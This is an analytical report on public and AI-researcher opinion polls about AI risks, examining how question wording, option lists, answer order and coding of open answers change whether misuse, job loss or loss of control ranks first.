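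The wording probably raised concern about both items somewhat. "Our rivals" could mean Russia or China, but in an election poll a Democrat might have thought of Republicans and a Republican of Democrats, so nearly everyone had a rival to worry about. The jobs item was also strongly worded, asking about "too many" people losing work "permanently". However, someone who expected painful but temporary unemployment might not have been concerned.

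Loss of control was not one of the four concerns. In a separate question, 67% of respondents agreed that AI will have unpredictable consequences "that people will ultimately not be able to control", while 14% disagreed and 18% didn't know. The press release, Ipsos' *Most Americans support government regulation of AI* (2025), put this figure in the same sentence as the 71% who were concerned about job loss and left out political chaos. A reader could easily conclude that job loss was the top worry and loss of control a close second.

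The 67% who agreed with the statement about loss of control can't meaningfully be ranked against the levels of concern in the list, because people can agree with a prediction without worrying about it. The concern questions also had no "don't know" answer. The 67% figure would put loss of control third, just above AI companions, but counting only people who took a side would raise agreement to 83% and put it first.

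Ipsos also found that 58% agreed that the "uncontrollable effects" of AI could be so harmful that they might risk the future of humankind, while 20% disagreed and 20% didn't know. The statement combines loss of control with existential risk, so the result can't show which of them people had in mind. But it does show that leaving loss of control off a list of concerns doesn't mean few people believe in it.

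### Similar worries about technology in general

Some of the leading worries about AI are also common when the question doesn't mention AI. From 18 February to 1 March 2026, YouGov asked 2,177 US adult citizens from its opt-in panel about the effects of technology in general. It found that 84% were concerned about misinformation and 83% about personal privacy, a difference within the margin of error of about 3 points. Children's development concerned 79%, government surveillance 76%, radicalisation and extremism 75%, and political polarisation 74%.

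Far fewer, 41%, were concerned that a technology would end the human race. That total combines 14% who were very concerned with 26% who were somewhat concerned (the shares are rounded). The question covered any technology, which could include nuclear weapons and engineered viruses, so the figure doesn't measure worry about rogue AI specifically. People who had ever worked in technology gave similar answers, with 43% concerned about human extinction and 86% about misinformation.

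The results fit Anthropic's observation that the most common fears about AI all have precedents in older technologies. False stories spread on social media before chatbots could write them, and automation eliminated jobs long before it involved AI, but rogue AI has precedents only in fiction. In the YouGov survey, 53% thought social media had had a negative effect on society, compared with 43% for AI. People who rate AI misinformation as a serious worry may partly be expressing an older dislike of what they see online.

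Partisan differences were much larger on some other effects of technology. Economic inequality concerned 70% of Democrats and 44% of Republicans, and the gap on discrimination was also 26 points. Clearer Thinking found a similar but weaker pattern for AI. On extinction, 46% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans were concerned, a gap of nine points.

Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (2026) reported in October on Chapman University's latest survey of American fears, which covers AI alongside other kinds of fears. People were more afraid of what AI might do to politics or the economy than of cyberterrorism, climate change or not having enough money for the future. Neither AI item fits neatly into misuse or job loss, because harm to politics could be deliberate or accidental, and harm to the economy could mean lost jobs or a stock market crash. Some people who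 fear cyberterrorism may also expect the terrorists to use AI.

### Where each concern comes in the lists

The table below shows each concern's rank where it can be determined from the survey. The question formats differ, so the percentages are comparable only within a row.

| Survey | Highest misuse item | Job loss | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 20 harms from AI | Misinformation, 3rd (52%); if that doesn't count as misuse, criminal use, 4th or 5th | 1st (64%) | Rogue AI, last (27%) |
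| Travis M., 16 concerns about AI | Misinformation, 1st | 4th | Ceding control, 7th; superintelligence, 13th |
| Ipsos, 4 concerns about AI | Political chaos caused by rivals, 1st (77%) | 2nd (71%) | Not on the list |
| YouGov, technology in general | Misinformation, 1st (84%); if that doesn't count as misuse, government surveillance (76%) | No figure | No figure |

Misuse ranks above rogue AI, or something close to it, in the two lists that include both. Both surveys used people who had signed up to answer questions online, but the Quinnipiac University Poll, which reached a probability sample by telephone, found the same order when it offered only two answers. An error in one kind of sample is therefore unlikely to explain this ranking.

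The comparison favours misuse in one respect, because both lists contain several kinds of misuse and only one or two items on loss of control, so misuse has more chances to get a high score. This can't fully explain Anthropic's result, because rogue AI ranked last. It matters more for Clearer Thinking's result, where one kind of misuse ranked near the bottom and ceding control ranked in the middle.

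Surveys disagree on whether misuse or job loss ranks first. Job loss came first in Anthropic's survey and political chaos in the Reuters/Ipsos poll, and both leads are larger than chance would explain. The interviews took place less than four months apart, so public opinion is unlikely to have changed enough to explain the difference. The choice of items and the question format probably account for much of it.

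Concern about "job loss" can also mean concern about losing one's own job or about unemployment in general. Dreksler and colleagues found in a January 2025 overview that most people in North America and Europe didn't expect AI to replace them in their own jobs in the next few years, although people generally thought it more likely to raise unemployment than to lower it. Clearer Thinking's 403 respondents made a similar distinction about AI as a whole. 55% were highly concerned about its effects on society and 35% about its effects on their own lives, and only 2.4% were more concerned for themselves than for society.

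Ipsos asked about people in general losing their jobs, while Anthropic asked respondents to flag harms that concerned them personally. A retired teacher worried about her grandchildren's prospects could easily answer the Ipsos question, but on Anthropic's list she might flag job loss for their sake or skip it because she has no job to lose.

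## What people name when they are given no list

If misuse ranks above loss of control only because pollsters list more versions of it, the gap should shrink or vanish when people answer in their own words. Both AI researchers and members of the public have been asked to do so.

### AI researchers

For *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) asked people who had recently written papers on AI, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" The team, at University College London, found 165,226 such people and emailed a random sample of 99,516 in June and July 2024. The paper reports a response rate of 7.6%, but this includes everyone who started the questionnaire, and only 5.3% finished it. The final dataset has 4,260 people, of whom 3,718 answered the open question. About three quarters worked in universities or research organisations, and 81% were men.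 They came from at least 92 countries, though the questionnaire was only in English.

The team first tried software that groups answers by topic, found it unhelpful, and sorted the answers by hand. One researcher read a tenth of them and drew up 65 categories, which the team discussed and cut to 51. Each answer could go into up to three categories. The table shows the four largest categories and some smaller ones that concern misuse or loss of control.

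| Category | Share | The team's description, shortened |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% | Intentional harm by members of the public or criminals |
| Misuse | 9.9% | Incorrect or inappropriate use |
| Misinformation | 8.8% | AI spreading false or misleading content |
| Impact on jobs | 7.1% | AI replacing workers or reducing job opportunities |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% | Keeping AI in line with human values and control |
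| Existential risk | 3.4% | Catastrophic or irreversible harm from advanced AI |
| Advanced AI | 2.0% | Development of superintelligent or sentient systems |
| Manipulation | 1.9% | AI used to influence or control people |
| Disempowerment | 1.0% | People losing agency or meaning to automation |
| Fraud | 0.9% | AI used for scams or deception |

O'Donovan and colleagues emphasise that only 3% of researchers were most worried about existential risk, and call this a corrective to the focus on long-term dangers in AI safety. They criticise an earlier survey of 2,778 researchers for asking how likely AI was to cause human extinction or something similarly permanent, because that question leaves no room for other concerns. But a question about "one thing" also hides strong second worries, as does a list from which people can choose only one item.

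The 3% also leaves out many answers about control. Alignment and control, existential risk, advanced AI and disempowerment add up to 10.4%, or somewhat less if some answers were counted in two of these categories. That is three times the 3% figure and almost as high as malicious use. But answers about misuse are also spread across several categories. Malicious use, manipulation and fraud add up to as much as 13.4%, without counting anyone who wrote about misuse or misinformation, so misuse still ranks first when related categories are added together for both concerns.

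About half of the researchers (51%) thought that artificial general intelligence (AGI) was inevitable. The questionnaire didn't define the term, which usually means AI that matches people at most intellectual work. Worries about existential risk and alignment were rare, but more common among researchers who considered AGI inevitable (5%) than among those who did not (1%).

The team compared researchers with the public using a list of negative effects of AI, not the open question. The Office for National Statistics had used the same list with the UK public in 2023. Both groups most often chose disinformation, use of data without consent, and cybercrime. The fourth most common choice was worse customer service among the public and reduced social interaction among researchers. They disagreed far more about benefits. Fewer than 1% of researchers thought AI could have no positive impact on people's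 lives, compared with 36% of the public. Researchers and the public may therefore have similar worries, but choices from a list don't show what the public would name unprompted.

### The public

*Public Perceptions of AI* (2025), a report by the American online polling company Civiqs, covers 4,565 written answers to the question "In what ways do you think Artificial Intelligence is unsafe?" Mistakes and misinformation came first with 21%, followed by malicious use (14%), lack of control and regulation (12%), dependence and loss of critical thinking (11%), and job loss and other economic effects (9%). Deepfakes and AI becoming autonomous had 8% each, and privacy and bias had slightly smaller shares.

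Civiqs sorted the answers with the help of AI, and its staff reviewed the result. Each person was counted once, under the worry they expressed most strongly, so the shares add up to 100%. Malicious use leads autonomous AI by six points. The margin of error on that gap works out to 1.3 points before allowing for weighting, so the lead is unlikely to be due to chance. The one-point gap between job loss and autonomous AI could easily be due to chance.

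The word "unsafe" in the Civiqs question probably led fewer people to mention job loss, since someone may be very worried about being replaced by software without thinking the software is unsafe. One respondent said their main concern was the environment rather than safety, and others whose main concern wasn't safety may have answered the question as worded without saying so. The question also assumes that AI is unsafe in some way. Civiqs left out the small group who disagreed or weren't sure, so its percentages describe only people who reported a danger.

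Mistakes may have come first because people can see them. For *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2026) gave 960 people in the United States short scenarios about an invented chatbot. Participants were widely aware of failures in a chatbot's output, such as made-up facts, but often unaware of problems that begin earlier, such as in how developers collect and use data. Misalignment also usually begins earlier, in training. Someone who complains that a chatbot flatters them may be describing an effect of misalignment without using the word, and a researcher sorting answers into categories would have no reason to put that complaint under loss of control.

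In Britain, people raised misuse and job loss about equally often. In April 2026, YouGov had an AI system interview 1,263 adults. The system first asked them to imagine speaking to the leaders of the world's biggest AI companies and what they would want to say. It then chose follow-up questions based on each person's answers, asking at most 12 questions in all. Misuse and online harms came up in 32% of the interviews, jobs and the economy in 31%, and safety and catastrophic risk in 26%. The most common theme was a benefit, help with everyday tasks, at 53%, followed by the reliability of information.

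These figures measure something different from Civiqs's, because one interview could count towards several themes and a person could raise a subject without being very worried about it. The percentages are so much higher partly because a dozen questions give people time to get to their third or fourth concern. The participants had opted in to talking to an AI interviewer, and YouGov states that they don't represent the country. The sample leaves out people who dislike AI enough to refuse such a conversation.

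YouGov's safety theme also mixes loss of human control and existential risk with weapons and military use, so some of the 26% were talking about harm that people would do deliberately. Misuse therefore probably leads loss of control by more than six points.

### Sorting the answers

Short answers are often hard to classify. One AI researcher wrote that AI is a powerful tool that can be "misused in the wrong hands". O'Donovan and colleagues give this as their example of misuse, which they define as incorrect or inappropriate use. But "the wrong hands" suggests a criminal or a dictator, so another coder could reasonably have classified this answer, and many like it, as malicious use.

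Karanam, the survey's main coder, writes in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that subjective judgement shaped the categories. She describes "misuse" as a potential catch-all. Few of the people who mentioned it gave a specific case, so it was often unclear who would do the harm or whether they would intend it.

Merging malicious use and misuse into one category would make the result look much more decisive. Nearly 25% of answers fell into at least one of four categories: malicious use, misuse, overuse (3.3%) and uncritical use (3.0%). Overuse and uncritical use can account for at most 6.3 percentage points of that, so at least about 18% of answers must have mentioned malicious use or misuse. The share can't be higher than 20.5%, the sum of those two categories. The same answers could therefore support a headline that a fifth of AI researchers were most worried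 about misuse, nearly three times as many as named jobs, or that a tenth were, with jobs not far behind.

"It will take over" is even harder to code. Suppose three people write it. One has been watching science fiction and means that machines will seize power. Another, whose teenage son asks a chatbot what to say to his friends, means that people will stop thinking for themselves. The third, an illustrator whose clients have started generating their own pictures, means that AI will take over his work. Their answers belong under loss of control, dependence and job loss respectively, but the coder sees only the same four words and has to treat them alike.

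Such decisions could change the order in the Civiqs results, where dependence has 11%, job loss 9% and autonomous AI 8%. One percentage point is about 46 answers. If 150 people had written only that AI would take over, counting their answers under autonomous AI rather than job loss would raise autonomous AI by about three points and lower job loss by the same amount, so a single line in the coding instructions would determine which came first.

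Some answers are clear but contain two worries. One man told YouGov's interviewer that someone could fake a child's voice to trick a parent, and that he also worried about "the potential loss of control". YouGov quotes him under misuse. If his interview also counted towards the safety theme, both worries appear in the totals. Under Civiqs's rule, he would have gone into only one category, presumably for the faked voice, and his worry about control would not have been counted. A rule like this undercounts dangers that people tend to mention second.

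The Civiqs report splits misinformation across several categories. It puts a complaint that it is "too easy to spread misinformation" under mistakes, one about "bad actors spreading misleading or false information" under malicious use, and one about faked politicians' voices under deepfakes. The first complaint could well have been about people spreading lies on purpose. Adding deepfakes to malicious use would bring misuse to 22%, tied with mistakes as the largest category, although some of the people in the deepfakes category only disliked not knowing whether a picture was real.

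Another respondent wrote that they weren't afraid of AI but of "capitalists who want to replace workers with it." Civiqs counted this answer as job loss, but if asked to choose between harm by people using AI and harm by AI acting on its own, the respondent would almost certainly have chosen harm by people.

Even one company can define misuse differently in two countries. YouGov's British theme on misuse covers fraud, scams, deepfakes and abusive content, while in its American interviews YouGov defined the corresponding theme as preventing AI from enabling self-harm, violence, crime and security threats. A complaint about a deepfake of a politician would fit the British definition but might not fit the American one. A difference between the two countries' percentages could therefore come from the definitions alone.

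The usual safeguard is for two people to code the same answers separately and compare the results. Overall agreement can be misleading when a category is small. Suppose two coders each put 20 of 200 answers under loss of control, but only five of them are the same answers. They still agree on 85% of the 200, mostly because they both left out the same 165. Cohen's kappa, which discounts the agreement expected by chance, would be only 0.17, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Neither O'Donovan and colleagues nor Civiqs reports such a figure, so small differences between their categories deserve little weight.

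### Does the order hold?

One way to test the ranking is to count each concern narrowly and then broadly. In the table, the narrow count uses the single category that fits best, and the broad count adds any others that plausibly belong with it. The broad count for misuse includes misuse in the loose sense, misinformation, manipulation and fraud among the researchers, and deepfakes in the Civiqs poll. For loss of control, it includes the four categories that total 10.4% among the researchers, and the Civiqs category for lack of control and regulation.

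| Survey | Misuse, narrow | Misuse, broad | Loss of control, narrow | Loss of control, broad | Job loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| O'Donovan and colleagues | 10.6% | Up to 32.1% | 4.0% | Up to 10.4% | 7.1% |
| Civiqs | 14% | 22% | 8% | 20% | 9% |

Misuse ranks above loss of control whenever both are counted the same way, though by only two points in the broad Civiqs count. Loss of control could overtake misuse in the Civiqs poll if misuse were counted narrowly and loss of control broadly. Counting them that way would be hard to justify, because most of the answers Civiqs quotes on "lack of control" are about companies and regulators. One person, for example, asked who was monitoring the experts who write the code.

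The open answers therefore also put misuse above loss of control, as the lists do, but the gap is smaller than in Anthropic's survey, where rogue AI came last of 20 harms. Eight per cent of Civiqs's respondents brought up autonomous AI without prompting, about as many as brought up jobs. Job loss came first in Anthropic's survey but not in any of these, though people in the British interviews mentioned it as often as misuse.

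Loss of control was more prominent in a much larger 2026 poll by Public First, a British research firm, which questioned more than 18,000 people in 15 countries. *AI becomes a top global concern* (Zhang and Johnson) reports that job loss, loss of human control and misuse by bad actors were among the most common fears, and that many respondents described AI that "takes control" as a major source of anxiety. This is evidence against treating loss of control as a marginal worry. The poll also covered a far wider range of countries, including Nigeria, India, Brazil and Vietnam, than Civiqs and YouGov, which questioned people only in the United States and Britain.

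This doesn't change the order, however, because Zhang and Johnson give no percentage for "many" and don't rank the three fears. The phrase "takes control" is also nearly as ambiguous as "takes over", since a person could mean control of a country, a workplace or a teenager's attention. Dahlkamp's *People around the world see a winner on AI* (2026) reports that misinformation, deepfakes and job loss topped the list of concerns in the United States in the same poll. Loss of control may well rank higher in some of the other 14 countries.

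## How the options offered change the order

Job loss ranked first in Anthropic's survey and fourth in Clearer Thinking's, although both polled Americans in the last three months of 2025. Differences between the samples may explain part of the gap, but the answer options a pollster offers can also reverse a ranking even when people's opinions are the same.

### Splitting one concern into several

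In a hypothetical group of 100 people, 40 fear misuse most, 35 fear job loss most and 25 fear loss of control most. A poll that lists those three dangers and allows one choice will rank misuse first.

A second pollster replaces "misuse" with separate options for fraud, misinformation and weapons. The 40 people who fear misuse now split 15, 13 and 12 among the three. Job loss now ranks first, and loss of control moves from last in the first poll to second.

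A third pollster keeps the longer list but lets everyone choose three items. The misuse group picks all three kinds of misuse. The jobs group picks job loss, fraud and misinformation, and the loss-of-control group picks loss of control, misinformation and weapons.

| Item | One misuse item, choose one | Three misuse items, choose one | Three misuse items, choose three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | 40 | Not offered | Not offered |
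| Misinformation | Not offered | 13 | 100 |
| Fraud | Not offered | 15 | 75 |
| Weapons | Not offered | 12 | 65 |
| Job loss | 35 | 35 | 35 |
| Loss of control | 25 | 25 | 25 |

Job loss has 35 votes in every column, yet it comes second, then first, then fourth.

When people can make only one choice, splitting a concern into several options divides its votes and can lower its rank. If misuse has 40 votes and job loss has 35, one kind of misuse would need more than 35 of the 40, or seven eighths, to stay ahead of job loss. If misuse were split into two options with 20 votes each, both would fall behind job loss and loss of control. Readers can correct for a split by adding the votes back together, so three kinds of misuse with 15, 13 and 12 votes would total 40.

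When people can make several choices, splitting a concern into several items gets it more choices, and adding up those items no longer gives the share of people who chose it. In the last column, 100 people made 300 choices, 240 of them for the three misuse items. Readers need the share who chose at least one kind of misuse (here, everyone), which they can know only if the pollster publishes it.

In a rating question, respondents rate each item separately, so splitting misuse into several items doesn't divide its support, and it gives misuse more chances to rank first.

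The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) had members of the public rank statements about AI. The top statement was about avoiding overreliance on systems that people don't fully understand. Among categories of risk, the top one was misuse, which included misinformation, hate speech and help with violence. A reporter could therefore truthfully write that overreliance was the public's main concern, or that misuse was the main risk.

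### Leaving an item out

*Questions and Answers in Attitude Surveys* (1981), by Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser, contains the classic evidence on missing options. In one of its many split-sample experiments, some respondents named the country's most important problem in their own words, and others chose from a list that had no item on energy. The experiment took place in early 1977, during a bitter winter with fuel shortages. About a fifth of the people who answered in their own words mentioned energy. Hardly anyone given the list did, although they were free to.

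Schuman and Jacqueline Scott showed the opposite effect in *Problems in the Use of Survey Questions to Measure Public Opinion* (1987). They listed four problems that people rarely raise: the quality of public schools, pollution, legalised abortion and energy shortages. Only 2.4% of respondents named any of the four unprompted. When given the list, 60% chose one of them, even though the question invited people to name a different problem. Schuman and Scott also asked about the most important event or change of the previous half-century. About 1% named the invention of the computer unprompted, while 30% picked it from a list.

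A list of options can therefore hide people's fear of rogue AI or make them seem to have one. Neither experiment shows that people who were given the list answered insincerely. Someone can sincerely believe that schools are the country's biggest problem but not think of them until an interviewer mentions them.

Almost every list of AI risks offered to the public in 2023 had a different top risk. AI Impacts' *Surveys of US public opinion on AI* (2022, updated until January 2024) includes several of these polls. In March 2023, Public First offered seven risks from advanced AI, and rising unemployment came first. In July, the Harvard CAPS/Harris poll offered five, and respondents most often regarded misinformation (79%) and massive fraud (75%) as real. The same month, AI "being used to hack your personal data" came first on another list of seven, at 81%. In August, YouGov found most concern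 about deepfakes, at 85%. The public is unlikely to have changed its mind about the main danger three times in those five months, though opinion may have moved a little.

Pollsters can limit their influence on the results by building the list from what people already say. Clearer Thinking searched the internet for expressions of concern about AI and added worries its staff had heard. A list made this way is less likely to miss a common fear, though people who post about AI online may have unusual fears.

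### Merging several concerns into one

A broad item can collect support from people who disagree about the danger. A separate question in Zhang and Dafoe's 2018 survey covered global risks such as water crises and terrorist attacks. Its item on AI, according to GovAI's *Topline questionnaire*, covered "intended or unintended consequences" that cause widespread harm to people, the economy and the environment. That would include terrorists with an AI-designed virus, a misaligned system that nobody could stop, and perhaps a wave of unemployment. The item's score can't show which of these respondents had in mind.

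AI Impacts reports that AI came around last of the 15 risks, even though its item combined so much. A merged item can still miss concern about the harms it covers if other items cover them too. Large-scale cyberattacks, for example, had their own item, so a respondent who feared AI-assisted hacking could express that fear without giving AI a high score.

The year before, half of the respondents in a Morning Consult poll had agreed that AI was humanity's greatest existential threat, and 31% had disagreed. Morning Consult mentioned no other threat in the question, so a respondent who would have ranked nuclear war higher if it had been listed could easily agree.

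### Choosing one item or judging each

Two polls from April 2023 show a similar contrast. YouGov asked people how likely each of nine possible threats was to end the human race, and 44% said AI was at least somewhat likely to do so. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, asked people to choose the most likely cause of human extinction from five threats and "some other cause", and only 4% chose AI.

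These answers don't conflict, because a danger that everyone ranks second gets no votes when people can pick only one. Letting people pick several has the opposite weakness, since their third worry then counts as much as their first.

The answer scale also matters. In July 2023, the AI Policy Institute (AIPI), a US think tank that advocates caution on AI, asked in a poll whether AI could accidentally cause a catastrophe. *Poll Shows Overwhelming Concern About Risks From AI as New Institute Launches*, AIPI's press release, reported that 86% believed it could, though its opening lines gave 83%. AI Impacts breaks the 86% down into 28% who called it extremely likely, 25% very likely and 33% somewhat likely. Another 7% answered "not at all". Three of the scale's answers counted as yes and only one as no. Without the "somewhat likely" group, the 86% falls to 53%.

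On the same scale, 76% were concerned about AI as a threat to the human race, again with 33% "somewhat" concerned. In April, YouGov had found 46% concerned that AI would cause the human race to end. The wording and the samples also differed, so the 30-point gap can't all be attributed to the scale.

### The order of the answers

People who read a long list tend to favour items near the top. Jon Krosnick and Duane Alwin tested this in *An Evaluation of a Cognitive Theory of Response-Order Effects in Survey Measurement* (1987), using the 1984 General Social Survey, a face-to-face survey of American adults. Respondents received a card listing 13 qualities a child might have, such as honesty and good manners, and chose the three most important. A randomly selected group received the list in reverse order. Respondents were more likely to choose a quality when it appeared early in the list, and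 the effect was stronger among people with less education and a smaller vocabulary.

Krosnick and Alwin's explanation is that choosing carefully from 13 items is hard work, so many people stop reading once they have found three acceptable answers, which puts the later items at a disadvantage. The theory predicts the reverse when an interviewer reads the options aloud, because the last ones are freshest in memory. Schuman and Presser had found this in a question about oil supplies with two possible answers. Each answer did more than ten points better when it came last.

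Quinnipiac also asked its head-to-head question by telephone and offered two answers. In the worst case for its result, interviewers always read "AI being used by humans" last, and this raised its share by 12 points compared with reading it first. Averaging the two orders would then move six points from human use to autonomous agents, changing the result from 52% against 33% to 46% against 39%. Human use would still lead, and the order effect would have to be about 19 points to produce a tie.

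Pollsters usually deal with order effects by varying the order of the answers, which adds almost nothing to a poll's cost. In an October 2023 poll about AI and the coming presidential election, AP-NORC (2023) gave half of its 1,017 respondents the answers in reverse order. Any advantage of coming first then goes to different answers in the two halves and largely cancels out in the total. For a long list, a new random order for each respondent works better, because reversal leaves the middle items in the middle. Neither method makes people read more carefully, so those who choose the first plausible item they see will add votes at random, which makes the differences between items look smaller than they are.

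### Vivid, loaded and abstract wording

How a danger is described can affect how many people think it likely. In a survey by Morning Consult and the Stevens Institute of Technology that AI Impacts also lists, 63% of respondents thought it likely that AI would "control too much of everyday life", while 51% thought it likely that humans would be unable to control AI. Both could be called loss of control, but someone frustrated by existing automation, such as automated phone menus, may feel that the first has already happened.

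Other items include an argument. In July 2026, Morning Consult asked 2,202 registered voters about possible effects of building data centres, the warehouses of computers that run AI systems. *Data Center National Polling* (2026), published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), reports that 77% were concerned about agreements negotiated without public input, "sidelining voters who deserve a say". It would be odd for voters to disagree that they deserve a say, so an item that mentioned only the negotiations might well have scored lower. Ranking this item against a neutrally worded one would therefore partly reflect the difference in wording.

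People can rate AI risks higher when the risks are named than when they are left implicit in concrete examples. For *Rethinking AI Literacy Education in Higher Education*, Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026) asked 139 people, mostly graduate students in computing and data science in the United States, to rate 12 named AI risks from 1 to 5. They then rated the risk in ten descriptions of AI in use that did not name the danger, such as a smart-home assistant that learns its owner's habits. The average rating fell from 3.70 for the named risks to 2.98 for the descriptions, and the order of the risks changed too.

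| Risk | Rating when named (place of 12) | Rating as a scenario (place of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse or abuse | 4.01 (1st) | 2.90 (7th) |
| Misinformation | 3.95 (3rd) | 3.29 (2nd) |
| Autonomous weapons | 3.81 (joint 5th) | 3.45 (1st) |
| Job loss | 3.69 (8th) | 2.82 (8th) |
| Bias | 3.37 (11th) | 3.10 (5th) |

The large apparent drop for misuse may not be real. Yu and colleagues count a scenario about public surveillance as misuse in one table, but in another they match it with "ethical implications" and list no scenario for misuse. A student who thinks surveillance cameras keep the streets safe would see little misuse in them. With so few people, misuse's lead of 0.06 over misinformation in the named list could also easily be due to chance.

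The study doesn't isolate the effect of wording, because the same students answered both parts rather than being randomly assigned to one. The scenarios also described useful products, such as a speaker that turns the heating on before its owner gets home, so a lower rating may reflect the benefits. Still, the result gives reason to doubt that a concrete example always frightens people more than an abstract label such as "privacy".

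In *What do people know about data centers?*, Plautz and Marshall (2026) report a Politico and Public First poll in which 49% of people who had voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 supported a plan to build more data centres in the United States. When the question described a push by President Trump to develop AI models by building data centres, support in that group was 28%. Among voters undecided about the midterm elections, it fell from 36% to 15%. Trump's name probably caused most of the drop, since support fell most among Democrats and the undecided. But the second question also introduced AI, and Plautz and Marshall don't report a version with only one of the two changes, so it is hard to separate their effects.

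### Human-like descriptions of AI

Polls about loss of control often use language that makes AI sound like a person, such as "goes rogue" or "takes over". If such language made people more afraid, using it in a survey would overstate the fear of misalignment, but avoiding it would understate how strongly people respond to ordinary news reports.

In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested the idea with Americans recruited online between January and May 2026. Participants answered questions about AI before and after reading seven or eight pages of edited articles. Most read about either large language models (the technology behind chatbots) or the recommendation systems that suggest films and products. For each technology, a random half of the readers got a version that described the technology in human terms. One passage in that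 version says that nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", while the plainer version refers to "the mechanisms behind them".

The team kept the answers of the 815 people who passed a reading test and compared how far each group's opinions had moved on 13 outcomes, including who should take responsibility for harm, whether humans might lose control, and whether AI would replace workers. With both technologies combined, the results for 12 of the 13 outcomes pointed to little or no effect of the human-like language. The result for whether AI would match human teachers was inconclusive.

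Hou and colleagues measured this with Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data. A factor of 5 in favour of no effect means the observed answers were five times as probable if the language made no difference as if it did. Unlike an ordinary significance test, a Bayes factor can distinguish evidence of no effect from data that are too weak to tell.

For the articles on language models alone, the data were too weak to show whether the human-like wording affected answers about loss of control. The clear evidence of no effect came from the articles on recommendation systems, which few people worry about losing control of, and from the combined groups. The reading test also removed 19% of the readers of the plain articles on language models and 12.5% of the readers of the human-like version, so the two groups may have differed slightly when the team compared them.

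Of the 815 people, 97 instead read articles about catastrophic risks from AI. Afterwards, they had a worse view of AI's effect on society and less confidence in safety testing, so the method could detect a change. The articles' content evidently mattered more than whether they made AI sound human.

The experiment makes it less likely that phrases such as "rogue AI" inflate the numbers, but it doesn't rule it out. Participants weren't asked to rank loss of control against misuse or job loss, and the human-like language was in neutral articles they read beforehand, not in the answers they chose from. A phrase that makes little difference over eight pages could make more in an answer only a few words long. Hou and colleagues also leave open the possibility that human-like language has effects that build up over years of reading about AI.

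### The electricity poll

In February 2026, *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (Draeger, 2026) reported that job loss ranked below two concerns about electricity. Job loss "as AI improves" was the biggest worry for 21% of Americans, compared with 29% for higher electricity costs and 24% for blackouts.

Public First conducted the original poll online for Politico, questioning 2,093 adults from 16 to 19 January. According to Plautz and Marshall, it actually asked about the drawbacks of building data centres in the United States. Electricity is an obvious answer to that question, but people who expect a chatbot to take their jobs have no particular reason to mention it. The 21% may not even have been thinking of automation, since a new data centre could also eliminate jobs by displacing a local business.

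People may also name a drawback without worrying about it. Half of the respondents supported building more data centres, and E&E News' *The tech industry's political maze on AI data centers* describes most voters as "blasé" about having one in their area.

People could probably choose several answers in this poll, although Plautz and Marshall's chart labels the figures as the "main drawback". Viral Trends Report (2026), a blog that reposted an account of the poll, adds that 23% thought the projects would cost the taxpayer money. Together with electricity bills, blackouts and job loss, that makes 97%, which would leave only 3% for pollution, noise, every other drawback and everyone without an opinion if each person had chosen one answer. If people could choose several, it is also wrong to call 29% the share whose "biggest concern" was electricity.

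Splitting one concern into two options would also have affected the result. Electricity bills and blackouts are both worries about the power supply, and both ranked above job loss. If respondents could choose several answers, listing the two separately gave that worry two chances to outrank job loss. Among people aged 18 to 24, however, 30% chose job loss, which put it above both electricity items.

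Other polls on data centres show that even the narrower ranking is unstable. In a summer poll run with the pollster TIPP, Issues & Insights (2026) asked people which effect of a large data centre near their community would concern them most. Higher electricity costs came first (37%), followed by greater demand on the grid (21%), noise and environmental impacts, offered as a single item (14%), and water use (13%). Each person chose one answer, so the two electricity items can be added together, for a total of 58%.

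Climate Power, a group that campaigns for clean energy, had respondents choose between two concerns at a time for its *AI Data Center Research Brief Deck* (2026). They chose utility costs and excessive energy consumption 64% of the time. The average concern must win half of its match-ups, so 64% is a clear lead but far from unanimous.

The Salata Institute's *On data centers, local vibes matter more than electricity prices* (2026) reports on a poll by researchers at Harvard and MIT. Many Americans in the poll were more concerned about what data centres would do to life in their community than about electricity prices. Stephen Ansolabehere, the Harvard political scientist who worked on the poll, told Axios that quality of life doesn't often get "voiced very clearly" in public discussion (*Electricity rates aren't top concern about data centers, poll shows*, 2026). Pollsters can easily leave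 such a concern off their list of options.

### When catastrophe came first

In 2023, AIPI publicised a ranking quite unlike the usual one, in which Americans' top priority for AI was preventing dangerous and catastrophic outcomes, far ahead of jobs and bias. Two questions from its polls that autumn show how much such a ranking can depend on the options offered.

In early September, YouGov polled 1,118 voters for AIPI and asked which threats to focus on. AIPI's *Overwhelming Majority of Voters Believe Tech Companies Should be Liable for Harm* gives the options as "powerful unknown threats", preferred by 46%, and "weaker known near term threats", preferred by 22%. This wording favors the first option, since few people would choose to focus on the weaker of two threats. A respondent who considered job loss both near and severe had no suitable answer, which may be one reason about a third of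 the sample chose neither.

The second question was part of a poll of 1,132 registered voters about President Biden's executive order on AI. According to AIPI's announcement, 71% thought it most important to restrict AI's potentially dangerous capabilities, and 15% preferred expanding consumers' access and lowering prices. The options didn't include job loss, fraud or bias, so the result can't be used to rank catastrophe against those harms.

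Neither question separates misuse from loss of control. "Powerful unknown threats" could include a terrorist's new weapon as easily as a misaligned system. The same September poll could support a headline about misuse, since 65% preferred keeping AI out of the hands of bad actors, while 22% preferred providing its benefits to everyone.

When AIPI launched that summer, it announced that it would focus on policies to prevent catastrophe and reduce the risk of extinction, because so much of the public discussion was about jobs. Its 2023 questions are good evidence that voters preferred caution to cheap access, but poor evidence that they feared catastrophe more than everyday harms, especially since the hacking of personal data was at the top of AIPI's own July 2023 list of seven risks.

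### What survives, and how to test the rest

Misuse still ranks above rogue AI despite most of these effects, and it does so across different kinds of question. Quinnipiac's question had no list of options that could split the answers, and its result would hold even with a large order effect. Civiqs and University College London found the same order without giving respondents any answers to choose from. AI Impacts reviewed the American polls of 2023 and likewise found that misinformation, automation and privacy or hacking stood out more than losing control of AI.

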